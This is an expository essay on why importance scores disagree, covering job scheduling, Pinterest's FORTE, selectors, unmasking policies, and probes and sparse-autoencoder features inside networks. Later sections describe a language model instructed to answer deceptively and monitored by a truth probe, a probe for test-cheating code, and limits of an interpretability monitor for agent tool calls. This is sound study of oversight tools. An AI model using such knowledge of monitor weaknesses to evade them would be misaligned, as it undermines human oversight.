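Job profile (job type, model type, priority and whether the job generates content) has the largest Shapley contribution but only the third-largest ablation loss. Duration, the length of time declared for the job, has the largest ablation loss.

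Zhang and Liao give two reasons. One is that job profile contains four inputs, and a larger group can accumulate a larger total. Job profile contributes 0.25 per input, against 0.66 for duration and 0.47 for GPU model, which puts the top three in the same order as the ablation. But a larger group does not always have a larger total. Four inputs that carried the same information and pushed the score the same way would roughly share the credit that one of them would get alone. The total grows when the inputs add different information, or when they push the score in opposite directions and taking absolute values keeps their contributions from cancelling. Adding the signed scores within each group before taking the absolute value would show how much of the total comes from this lack of cancellation.

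The other reason is that ablation measures whether the remaining inputs can substitute for the missing ones. They could plausibly substitute for job profile, since the GPU model and the duration probably reveal something about the type of job, but Zhang and Liao did not test how well the other inputs predict job profile. Job profile may also be a weaker predictor. A model trained on job profile alone reached an AUC of 0.615, compared with 0.657 for duration and 0.622 for GPU model.

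The losses are reported without confidence intervals. The 95% interval for the full model's AUC is about ±0.006, so duration's lead of 0.026 over GPU model is fairly secure, but GPU model's lead of 0.008 over job profile is less so.

Deployment correlation might have ranked duration low. Jobs became ready in 47.3% of all runs, but in 56.1% of the tenth with the shortest declared durations and 64.3% of the tenth with the longest. The relationship is roughly U-shaped, and the predicted chances should follow it because they are well calibrated. Pearson's r would miss much of such a pattern, as with the insurance policy that reviewed both very small and very large claims.

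Zhang and Liao tested the scheduler by replaying past jobs on simulated clusters, admitting them in a new order and looking up in the trace whether each had become ready. On average across 90 configurations, jobs that never became ready held 43.6% of the GPUs when the scheduler admitted jobs in order of arrival, and 27.2% when it used the predictions. Perfect knowledge of which jobs would become ready would have lowered the figure to 18.3%.

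They did not repeat the replay with each group removed, so the table gives losses in AUC, not in wasted GPUs. In the closest test, they replaced the predictor with simple lookups of past readiness rates. A lookup by job type and duration left 33.9% of the GPUs wasted, and one by job type and GPU model left 34.7%. These lookups use fewer inputs than the predictor but are also a cruder way of learning, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

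The replay assumes that a job's readiness does not depend on when the scheduler admits it. Zhang and Liao acknowledge that this assumption could fail, because jobs that start together compete for resources and a machine may already have the software a job needs. Two of the inputs, the scheduling delay and the number of requests on the same machine, also depend on earlier admissions. In live use the policy would change its own inputs, and the loss for that group might not stay small.

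### Screening inputs before a live test

Pinterest's models take tens to thousands of inputs, and each one costs money to collect, store and serve. Arun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *FORTE*, describe the company's system for finding inputs to remove:

1. Every day, run the frozen model on recorded cases with one input shuffled, or masked with an empty value, and record the change in performance. Repeat for every input.
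2. Choose inputs that stay near the bottom of the ranking over time, and disturb the whole set together.
3. Retrain the model without the set and compare it with the current model.
4. Run an A/B test, in which some users get the retrained model and others the current one, for several weeks.

The tests are ordered by the time and traffic they require. On 3 million cases, testing one more input on the frozen model takes 41 seconds, because the model and data are loaded only once for all the tests. Retraining typically takes days, and live tests must share limited traffic. To save computation, FORTE shuffles each input only once and uses more cases instead. With the same amount of computation, one shuffle of 150,000 cases gave a ranking closer to that of a much larger sample than ten shuffles of 15,000 did.

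The joint test is needed because inputs with small separate scores can have a large combined effect. Suppose a linear policy spreads a total weight of 1 equally over 50 identical inputs, each with variance 1. By the earlier formula, shuffling one of them raises the squared error by 2 × 0.02² = 0.0008, so the 50 separate scores add up to 0.04. Shuffling all 50 inputs together raises the squared error by 2.

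Arun and colleagues measured such effects in Pin Ranker, a model that predicts whether users will open, click through, save or download an image post (a Pin). They took 189 groups of inputs that had passed the individual test. When they shuffled each group alone, the changes in AUC for predicting which Pins users open summed to a gain of 6.554%. Shuffling all the groups together gave a gain of only 3.084%. As they shuffled more groups together, the gain peaked at 3.899% after 64 groups and then fell, so many later groups were harmless to shuffle alone but harmful to shuffle after the others.

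Selection could explain some of the difference, because choosing groups with favourable scores also favours lucky shuffles, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. For click prediction, the changes in AUC from shuffling the groups separately added up to a loss of 10.698%, while shuffling them together produced a gain of 1.996%, averaged over 20 orders of shuffling. Some inputs are certainly redundant, because the model reads them in two places. One such input scored +0.080% in one place and −0.050% in the other, and the researchers regard only the combined effect as well defined.

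The model that scores how relevant a Pin is to a search had 111 inputs. FORTE produced three candidate sets for removal, of 32, 48 and 59 inputs, each containing the one before. When the model was retrained without each set, its accuracy on human-labelled test cases changed by at most 0.0011. In the live test, none of the three retrained models significantly reduced search relevance, but the one without 59 inputs worsened a secondary measure that Pinterest does not allow to fall. Pinterest removed the set of 48. For Pin Ranker, eight inputs passed every stage, and removing them cut the number of trained parameters by 29.9%.

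The 11 extra inputs in the rejected search model therefore had almost no retraining loss offline, but the model that used them failed live. Arun and colleagues do not establish why. The inputs may have mattered for something the offline test did not measure, or the new rankings may have changed how users behaved. The failure may also have been due to chance, since each of the three models was tested on several live measures.

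FORTE's results show that a low frozen-policy score can be a useful guide to a low retraining loss. This fits the earlier formulas, in which the best linear policy's retraining loss is never more than half the shuffling score. An input with a high shuffling score may still be replaceable, but FORTE rarely finds such inputs because its first test screens them out. It therefore probably misses some savings, and its results cannot show how often high-scoring inputs are replaceable.

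### Inputs that overlap by construction

Some policies receive inputs that a program computes from their other inputs. These add no information in principle, but a learner may still need them.

Crosse, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model*, trained a policy to choose, for each student, which of five models to use to predict whether the student will drop out of a computer science course on the edX platform. The policy learned from recorded cases to imitate an oracle, which is given the outcome and picks the model that assigned that outcome the highest probability.

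The full policy's 38 inputs are 28 measures of the student's activity, a marker for online or in-person teaching, the five models' predicted probabilities, and four summaries of those probabilities. Crosse and colleagues retrained the policy with only the five probabilities and tested both versions offline.

| Measure | 38 inputs | 5 inputs | Retraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the oracle | 0.508 | 0.386 | 0.122 |
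| Accuracy, 800 training and 200 test cases | 0.752 | 0.748 | 0.004 |
| Accuracy, 8,000 training and 2,000 test cases | 0.753 | 0.747 | 0.006 |

Removing 33 inputs made the policy much worse at imitating the oracle but barely changed its accuracy. In 77.8% of the training cases, at least two of the five models were right, so the policy could disagree with the oracle and still use a correct prediction.

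In the smaller experiment, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 0.017 to a gain of 0.010. Crosse and colleagues rightly caution that finding no clear difference does not prove that the 33 inputs are uninformative, because another learner or a larger training set might make use of them. The inputs may help a little, since the full policy was ahead at all four training sizes in the larger experiment. With the largest training set, however, its lead was 0.006, or only 12 of the 2,000 test students.

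The small loss after retraining also means little because the selector gained little accuracy from any of its inputs. Always using the model with the best training accuracy, which requires no inputs, scored 0.744 on the larger test. The full selector's advantage was therefore 0.009, and removing the 33 inputs eliminated two-thirds of it. The full selector had no advantage over the single model that turned out best on the test cases.

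The five models compute their probabilities from the activity measures and the teaching marker. A perfect learner could therefore compute the probabilities itself instead of receiving them as inputs. The activity measures may also contain information that the probabilities leave out. Crosse and colleagues did not test a policy without the probabilities, but a study of text generation made this kind of comparison.

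Sakurai, Xu and Yoon (2026), in *What Makes a Good Unmasking Policy?*, studied diffusion language models, which start with blanks and fill in several tokens (words or word fragments) at a time. At each step, a small policy decides which of the predicted tokens to make permanent. Accepting more tokens per step means running the large model fewer times, but the model cannot correct a bad token later.

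The researchers trained a separate policy for each set of inputs, keeping the policy's main network and the training procedure the same. One input was confidence, the probability of the most likely token. Another was the hidden state, the 4,096 numbers that the language model's final layer produces for each position. On benchmarks, they measured how many runs of the large model each policy needed to reach a given share of the accuracy obtained by filling in one token at a time. The table gives results for GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and MBPP, a set of programming tasks.

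| Benchmark | Accuracy target | Confidence only | Hidden state only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 98% | 52.9 | 105.3 | 42.1 |
| GSM8K | 95% | 39.0 | 51.9 | 37.1 |
| GSM8K | 90% | 33.5 | 51.9 | 31.8 |
| MBPP | 98% | 58.8 | not reached | 48.6 |
| MBPP | 95% | 51.9 | 99.4 | 48.6 |
| MBPP | 90% | 44.2 | 73.1 | 48.6 |

Hidden states were useful alongside confidence at high accuracy targets, but they were a poor replacement for it. At the 98% target on GSM8K, removing hidden states from the combined policy increased the number of runs by 10.8, while removing confidence increased it by 63.2. The 63.2 figure is sensitive to the exact target, because the hidden-state policy fell short of the target by only one question out of 1,319 at a setting that needed just 77.1 runs.

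At the 90% target on MBPP, removing the hidden states saved 4.4 runs, so the same input can have a positive or negative retraining loss depending on the accuracy target. On a harder mathematics benchmark, the combined policy did best up to the 95% target but fell just short of 98%, which the policy using confidence alone reached. The training settings list only one seed, so some of the smaller differences may come from variation between training runs.

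The large drop in performance when confidence is removed is probably due more to the learner's limits than to missing information in the inputs. A language model calculates its token probabilities from its final layer, so the hidden state should already determine the confidence. Sakurai and colleagues suggest that a small policy has trouble using so many numbers. This explanation fits the design, in which a linear step first reduces the hidden state's 4,096 numbers to 128. The policy would then have to recover the highest probability over the whole vocabulary from those 128 numbers, which is probably too hard for a network this small. The researchers did not test larger policies to see whether the drop would disappear.

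Unlike the edX selector, this policy works in a closed loop, because each accepted token changes the language model's next predictions. The researchers let every retrained policy generate complete answers, so their results include the effects on later predictions.

Two inputs can also be redundant when they describe the same thing in different words. *MODELLENS* (Cai, Mo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that recommends AI models for a new dataset without running them. The system learned from 1.62 million published results covering about 47,000 models. Its inputs include each model's identity number, name, written description, size and family.

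One report compared leave-one-out scores, the drops in performance when one input is missing, with Shapley-style scores. The model's name and description each helped considerably alone, but adding one to the other helped much less. Leave-one-out scores therefore understated both, while the Shapley-style scores still gave them credit. The two inputs overlap because a name often includes the model's family and size, which the description is likely to repeat.

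Cai and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the system for this comparison. Whether they did affects what the leave-one-out scores mean. During training, a model's identity number was sometimes replaced by a marker for "unknown", so the frozen system has learned to work without it. Names and descriptions were never missing during training, so if the researchers did not retrain the system, a drop in score from removing them could partly reflect its lack of training on blank inputs.

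### Known and conjectured causes

Most of the disagreements in these systems have a familiar explanation, but the researchers tested that explanation in only some of them.

| System | Scores that disagree | Test | Main explanation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU scheduler | Shapley contribution and ablation loss | Held-out runs; replay for the schedule | Group size and substitution | Inferred from how the scores work |
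| FORTE | Separate and joint shuffling | Recorded cases | Redundancy and interaction | Some inputs are known duplicates |
| FORTE | Offline retraining and live results | Live A/B test | Unknown | None |
| edX selector | Retraining loss by agreement and by accuracy | Offline | Several choices are equally good | Measured in the training cases |
| Unmasking policy | Retraining loss at different accuracy targets | Benchmarks, with the policy acting | Hidden states help mainly at high targets | Observed, but the reason is a hypothesis |
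| ModelLens | Leave-one-out and Shapley-style scores | Offline | Redundant name and description | Measured by comparing sets of inputs |

Redundancy is the most common explanation. The best evidence for it comes from comparing sets of inputs, as FORTE and ModelLens did. A simple check for the scheduler would be to remove job profile and GPU model together and retrain. If each can partly replace the other, the joint loss in AUC should be clearly larger than the sum of the separate losses, 0.0737, although an interaction between them could still hide the effect.

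None of the reports identifies a suppressor or a rare but important signal. This is only weak evidence that they are uncommon, because the researchers were not looking for them. Average accuracy and AUC would also hide a rare signal, though the measure that stopped the removal of 59 inputs at Pinterest could have detected one. The studies also could not reveal an unused proxy with a high deployment correlation, because none of them calculated deployment correlations.

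Each system also comes from a single setting, such as one Alibaba cluster or one introductory course. Researchers may be more likely to discuss importance scores when the rankings conflict, so these five published examples cannot show how often the measures disagree in working systems.

Pinterest is well placed to compare deployment correlations with the results of retraining. FORTE already runs the current models on recorded cases every day, so calculating the correlations would take very little extra work. The company would also have to retrain without some inputs that have high correlations or high shuffling scores, including a few chosen at random. It now mostly retrains without inputs that already look unimportant, and the widest disagreements between the two methods are likely to be among the other inputs.

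## Signals inside a network: readable or used

In a language model or a robot policy, the raw inputs are words or pixels, and a single one seldom means much. The signals of interest are often ones that the network computes for itself, such as whether a statement is true or whether a gripper is about to close. They are in its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. One signal usually spreads over many of these numbers, so researchers need special tools to find it and test it:

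- A probe is a small model, often a linear one, that predicts a concept from a network's activations. Researchers train it on labelled examples and leave the network itself unchanged.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and researchers name it after the cases in which it is active.
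- An activation ablation removes a direction or a feature from the activations while the network runs. Researchers then compare the output with the normal one.

Like a deployment correlation, a probe's accuracy shows that a signal is readable, meaning that it varies with the concept, but not that the network uses it. An activation can be an unused proxy, like the insurer's page count.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained an image network to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using pictures in which every waterbird was over water and every landbird over land. After ordinary training, accuracy was 51.6% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. They then added a penalty for letting the background direction affect the answer, and accuracy on the worst combination rose to between 93% and 97.7%, depending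 on the form of the penalty. Under three of these forms, the original background direction still detected the background almost perfectly, even though the classifier had largely stopped using it.

An ablation is better evidence of use because it changes the computation. But it normally leaves the network's weights frozen, so it belongs with the frozen-policy scores. It tests whether this network uses a signal, not whether a network trained without the signal would do worse. Interpretability papers often call a feature "necessary" if the frozen network fails without it, which is a weaker claim than saying that a network retrained without it would still do worse.

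### Features that a probe reads and features that drive the answer

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the two kinds of feature inside the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave it factual statements, told it to answer deceptively and recorded whether it answered True or False. An existing linear probe, applied to the model's activations just before the answer, separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. A published SAE split the same activations into 16,384 features. The test had four steps:

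1. Rank the features by how closely their directions align with the probe's weights.
2. Rank them again by how strongly the model's preference for True over False responds to a small change in each feature.
3. Form sets of equal size: shared features, which are near the top of both rankings; probe-only features, which are near the top of only the first; and random features.
4. Subtract each set's contribution from the activations, let the model finish and count the answers that flip.

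The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though fewer than one would be expected by chance. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing probe-only features flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The order was the same when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, but the gap narrowed to 12.2% versus 8.5%.

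They also compared several ways to choose 16 features, averaging over five seeds:

| What they removed | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | – |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 shared features | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 features to which the answer is most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.06 |
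| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The model still gave a valid True or False every time, so the flips did not come from a general breakdown. The amount removed doesn't explain the flips either. Removing the most aligned features flipped half as many answers as removing the shared ones, even though the most aligned features accounted for more than twice as much of the activations' size.

The gap between what can be read from a network and what the network uses is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The probe direction as a whole does affect some answers. Alignment was a poor guide because it doesn't account for how strongly a feature is active, much as ranking inputs by weight doesn't account for how little some of them vary. When the researchers took activity into account, 16 features chosen to reproduce the probe's output flipped almost as many answers as the whole direction. Tiwari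 and colleagues accept this and limit their criticism to alignment alone.

They also cite the direction of the flips as evidence of control. In one test of 800 statements, 86 answers went from True to False and only 4 went the other way. But the model had answered True to 710 of the statements, so 12% of the True answers flipped, compared with 4% of the False ones. This is a much smaller imbalance than in the raw counts.

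Ablating features as a group can hide strong effects. As the researchers removed more of the shared features, the share of flipped answers rose to 31% at 96 features and then fell to 10% at 126, because the later features pushed the answer in the opposite direction. A second experiment, on a probe for code that cheats its tests, failed because the SAE preserved only 26% of the probe's signal. Removing SAE features therefore barely changed the probe's output on the original activations. An analyst should check that the SAE represents a signal before concluding that the signal is unused.

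### Name features in GPT-2

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied GPT-2 small, an early language model, on prompts such as "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a book to". The right continuation is Mary, the name that appears only once. The logit difference is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the other name.

An SAE with 1,024 features, trained on one layer's activations at the end of the prompt, had at least one feature for each of the 16 names in the study. These features were strongly active when their name was the answer and almost silent when it was the repeated name. Removing one such feature lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on average on the prompts that had its name as the answer, and hardly changed the others. Munigety then removed several at once:

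| Features removed | Mean logit difference | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

This test is weak evidence for Munigety's conclusion that the features contribute to the answer but are not necessary because the network has redundant pathways, though that conclusion may be right. Each feature matters only for its own name, so removing fifteen features takes only roughly one relevant feature away from each prompt. If every prompt lost one, the mean would fall by about 0.67. It actually fell by 0.38, which fits a little over half of the prompts losing one. With an average lead of 3.7, the model should still get nearly all the answers right. A better test of redundancy would remove every feature related to one name and look only at the prompts that have that name as the answer.

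The most selective features were not the most influential. Munigety measured selectivity by dividing each feature's activity when its name was the answer by its activity when that name was repeated. Across ten features, this ratio correlated at −0.56 with the effect of ablation. With so few features, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in eleven. The ratio is also fragile, because a feature that is nearly inactive when its name is repeated can get a very large ratio even if it is only weakly active when the name is the answer.

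The difference between a feature being readable and being used was clearer after the prompts were reworded. With the new sentence structure, the features were almost as active as before and still detected their names perfectly, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. For the name Sid, it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. A monitor that checked only whether the features still tracked their names would have missed this drop.

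### A monitor for tool calls

A language model acting as an agent must decide at each step whether to call an outside tool, such as a search or a calculator. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained probes on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to predict, before each step, whether the step required a tool. The probes were right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B. Probes on the raw activations reached 81.8% and 81.0%, but they preferred SAE features because an auditor can inspect them.

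The labels came from the dataset's reference answers, so they record what the task required, not what the model did. When the researchers replayed 760 episodes with GPT-OSS, the model failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that required one. The probe flagged about three-quarters of these omissions, close to its success rate on all steps that required a tool. It therefore detected the need for a tool about as well when the model failed to call one as when it did. The probe may partly be detecting the subject of the request, since its strongest features have labels such as "numerical values" and "legal and formal language".

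The ablation covered only ten steps per model. Tatsat and Shater set the probe's top features to zero and ran the probe again:

| Model | Features removed | Probe decisions that flipped | Mean change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 5 | 3 of 10 | 0.236 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.431 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 20 | 4 of 10 | 0.384 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50 | 0 of 10 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 200 | 1 of 10 | 0.146 |

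Tatsat and Shater did not rerun the language model, so their experiment shows which features the monitor depends on. They acknowledge that it does not show whether the tool call depends on those features.

GPT-OSS may concentrate the signal in a few features while Gemma spreads it out. However, 4 flips in ten steps are compatible with a true flip rate anywhere between about 12% and 74%. The probes also differ in ways that could produce the same contrast. The GPT-OSS probe used 200 features and a penalty that tends to keep one of several similar inputs, while the Gemma probe used 2,000 features and a penalty that tends to share weight among similar inputs.

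### Forcing a feature on

Researchers can also steer a network by fixing a feature at a high value and watching what the network does. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, steered policies controlling simulated robot arms in a closed loop. They had named features after the movements that accompanied them. In the policy OpenVLA, steering a feature named for a movement raised the share of steps with that movement from at most 25% to at least 92%, for 12 of 14 movements. Steering random features had little effect.

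In another policy, π0.5, forcing a feature on moved the arm along the right axis but in the wrong direction. The feature was normally active before movements in one direction, but forcing it on cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. With random features, the share was 48%. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the reversal to the way π0.5 encodes its decisions, because supervised probes also pointed in the wrong direction. The two-input formulas for r allow a similar reversal, since an input with a small negative weight can correlate positively with the score if it rises and falls closely with an input that has a large positive weight.

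Steering shows that a feature can change the action, but not that the policy relies on it in normal use. The forced value is also a multiple of the highest value seen in normal use, so the policy may be responding to an unfamiliar situation.

An ablation can have the opposite problem and miss a direction that matters. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) trained SAEs on a small artificial network with known features. The better SAE had a direction that closely matched each of the 22 well-represented features, but two of these directions never became active when their feature was present. In both cases, the network had stored two features on one axis with opposite signs. The SAE can output only positive values, so its single direction responded to one feature and stayed at zero for the other. Ablating the direction therefore had no effect on the second feature, but pushing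 along it with the right sign changed that feature strongly. In GPT-2 small, Bal found that one of seven matches was inactive in this way. An ablation result should therefore be reported with how often the direction was active.

### Removing the filter or the pattern

An ablation also depends on which direction the researcher removes. Fel and colleagues apply to activations the earlier distinction between a decoder's filter, which extracts a signal, and its pattern, which shows where the signal appears. Suppose the activations z move along a direction v when a concept changes, and Σ is their covariance matrix. Then

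pattern = v, filter ∝ Σ⁻¹v

The difference between the average activations with and without the concept estimates the pattern. A least-squares probe estimates the filter, which points in a different direction from v so that other sources of variation cancel out.

The usual ablation, with the formula given in *Refit the Probe* (2026), projects out a direction u of length 1:

z′ = z − (u·z)u

Suppose the concept has variance 1 and pattern v. After projecting out a unit vector u, the concept's covariance with the remaining activations is v − (u·v)u, which is zero only when u is parallel to v. Projecting out the pattern therefore removes all linear information about the concept, while projecting out a filter that points in another direction leaves some of it.

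In the earlier suppressor example, the concept S and the disturbance D both have variance 1. The activations are z = (S + D, D), the pattern is (1, 0) and the filter is (1, −1).

Projecting out the filter subtracts S/2 from the first number and adds it to the second, so both become S/2 + D. The original reader subtracts one from the other and always gets zero, so S looks erased. But a new linear reader can still explain 20% of the variance in S from either number. If D had a variance of 0.01, the new reader could explain 96%.

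Projecting out the pattern leaves (0, D), which contains nothing about S. It also removes D from the first number. A method called LEACE avoids this side effect by measuring S with the filter and subtracting it along the pattern, which leaves (D, D). The table gives the squared error in predicting S, with both variances equal to 1:

| What is removed | Activations left | Original reader | Refitted reader |
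|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | S + D, D | 0 | 0 |
| Filter | S/2 + D, S/2 + D | 1 | 0.8 |
| Pattern | 0, D | 2 | 1 |
| S, by LEACE | D, D | 1 | 1 |

The "original reader" column works like a frozen-policy score, and the last column like a retraining loss. The original reader keeps its old weights, so it can fail even when the information is still there in another form. A refitted reader can use whatever information remains. ROAR retrains image classifiers for the same reason. After the pattern is gone, the original reader does worse than a constant guess because it still subtracts D from a number that no longer contains D.

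The later layers of a network also read signals using fixed weights, which may differ from the probe's. Suppose they read S from the first number alone. Projecting out the probe's filter would change that number to S/2 + D, and the layers' output might hardly change. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the concept.

The choice of direction also mattered in the bird experiments. With the image encoder frozen, a penalty along the difference of averages gave about 90% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, compared with about 80% for an ordinary probe's direction and 61% to 63% for the pure filter. An SAE contains both kinds of direction, since its encoder detects features and its decoder writes them back. Tiwari and colleagues measured each feature with the encoder and subtracted it along the decoder's direction.

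Removing the information a linear probe can read may leave information that a nonlinear probe can still read. When Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at the ninth layer of a network that was still training, a refitted linear probe could barely detect the background (AUC 0.59), but a nonlinear one scored above 0.98. LEACE had made the average activations for land and water equal, but the activations still varied differently around those averages. Two layers later, linear probes could read the background again. Whether information counts as removed therefore depends on the method used to read it, just as the loss after retraining depends on which learner is retrained.

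### Retraining without an internal signal

Refitting a probe changes only the probe, so a closer counterpart to retraining loss would block the signal and let the whole network adapt. The bird experiments come close to this. When the penalty acted on one fixed direction, the network moved the background information to a new direction, where the penalty had no effect, so Fel and colleagues had to recalculate the direction during training, usually every 100 steps.

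*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) compares frozen ablation with training under ablation. A model had learned an unwanted behaviour from training data that warned against it. Setting four related features to zero in the frozen model left the behaviour at 88%. Fine-tuning the model with those features held at zero reduced it to 0%. The paper's explanation is that redundant circuits compensated in the frozen model and that only changing the weights could remove the behaviour. However, the fine-tuning might have removed it without the ablation, and checking this would require the same fine-tuning with the features left on.

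A feature is also hard to track when the weights change. In *Cyclic Ablation* (2025), fine-tuning altered a language model's activations so much that the old SAE no longer described them. Continuing to block the same numbered features badly damaged the model's ability to predict text. A function could also move to features that the researchers had already counted as removed. Disagreement is the same column in the insurer's data before and after retraining, but researchers have to find an internal feature again in each new network and decide whether it is the same one.
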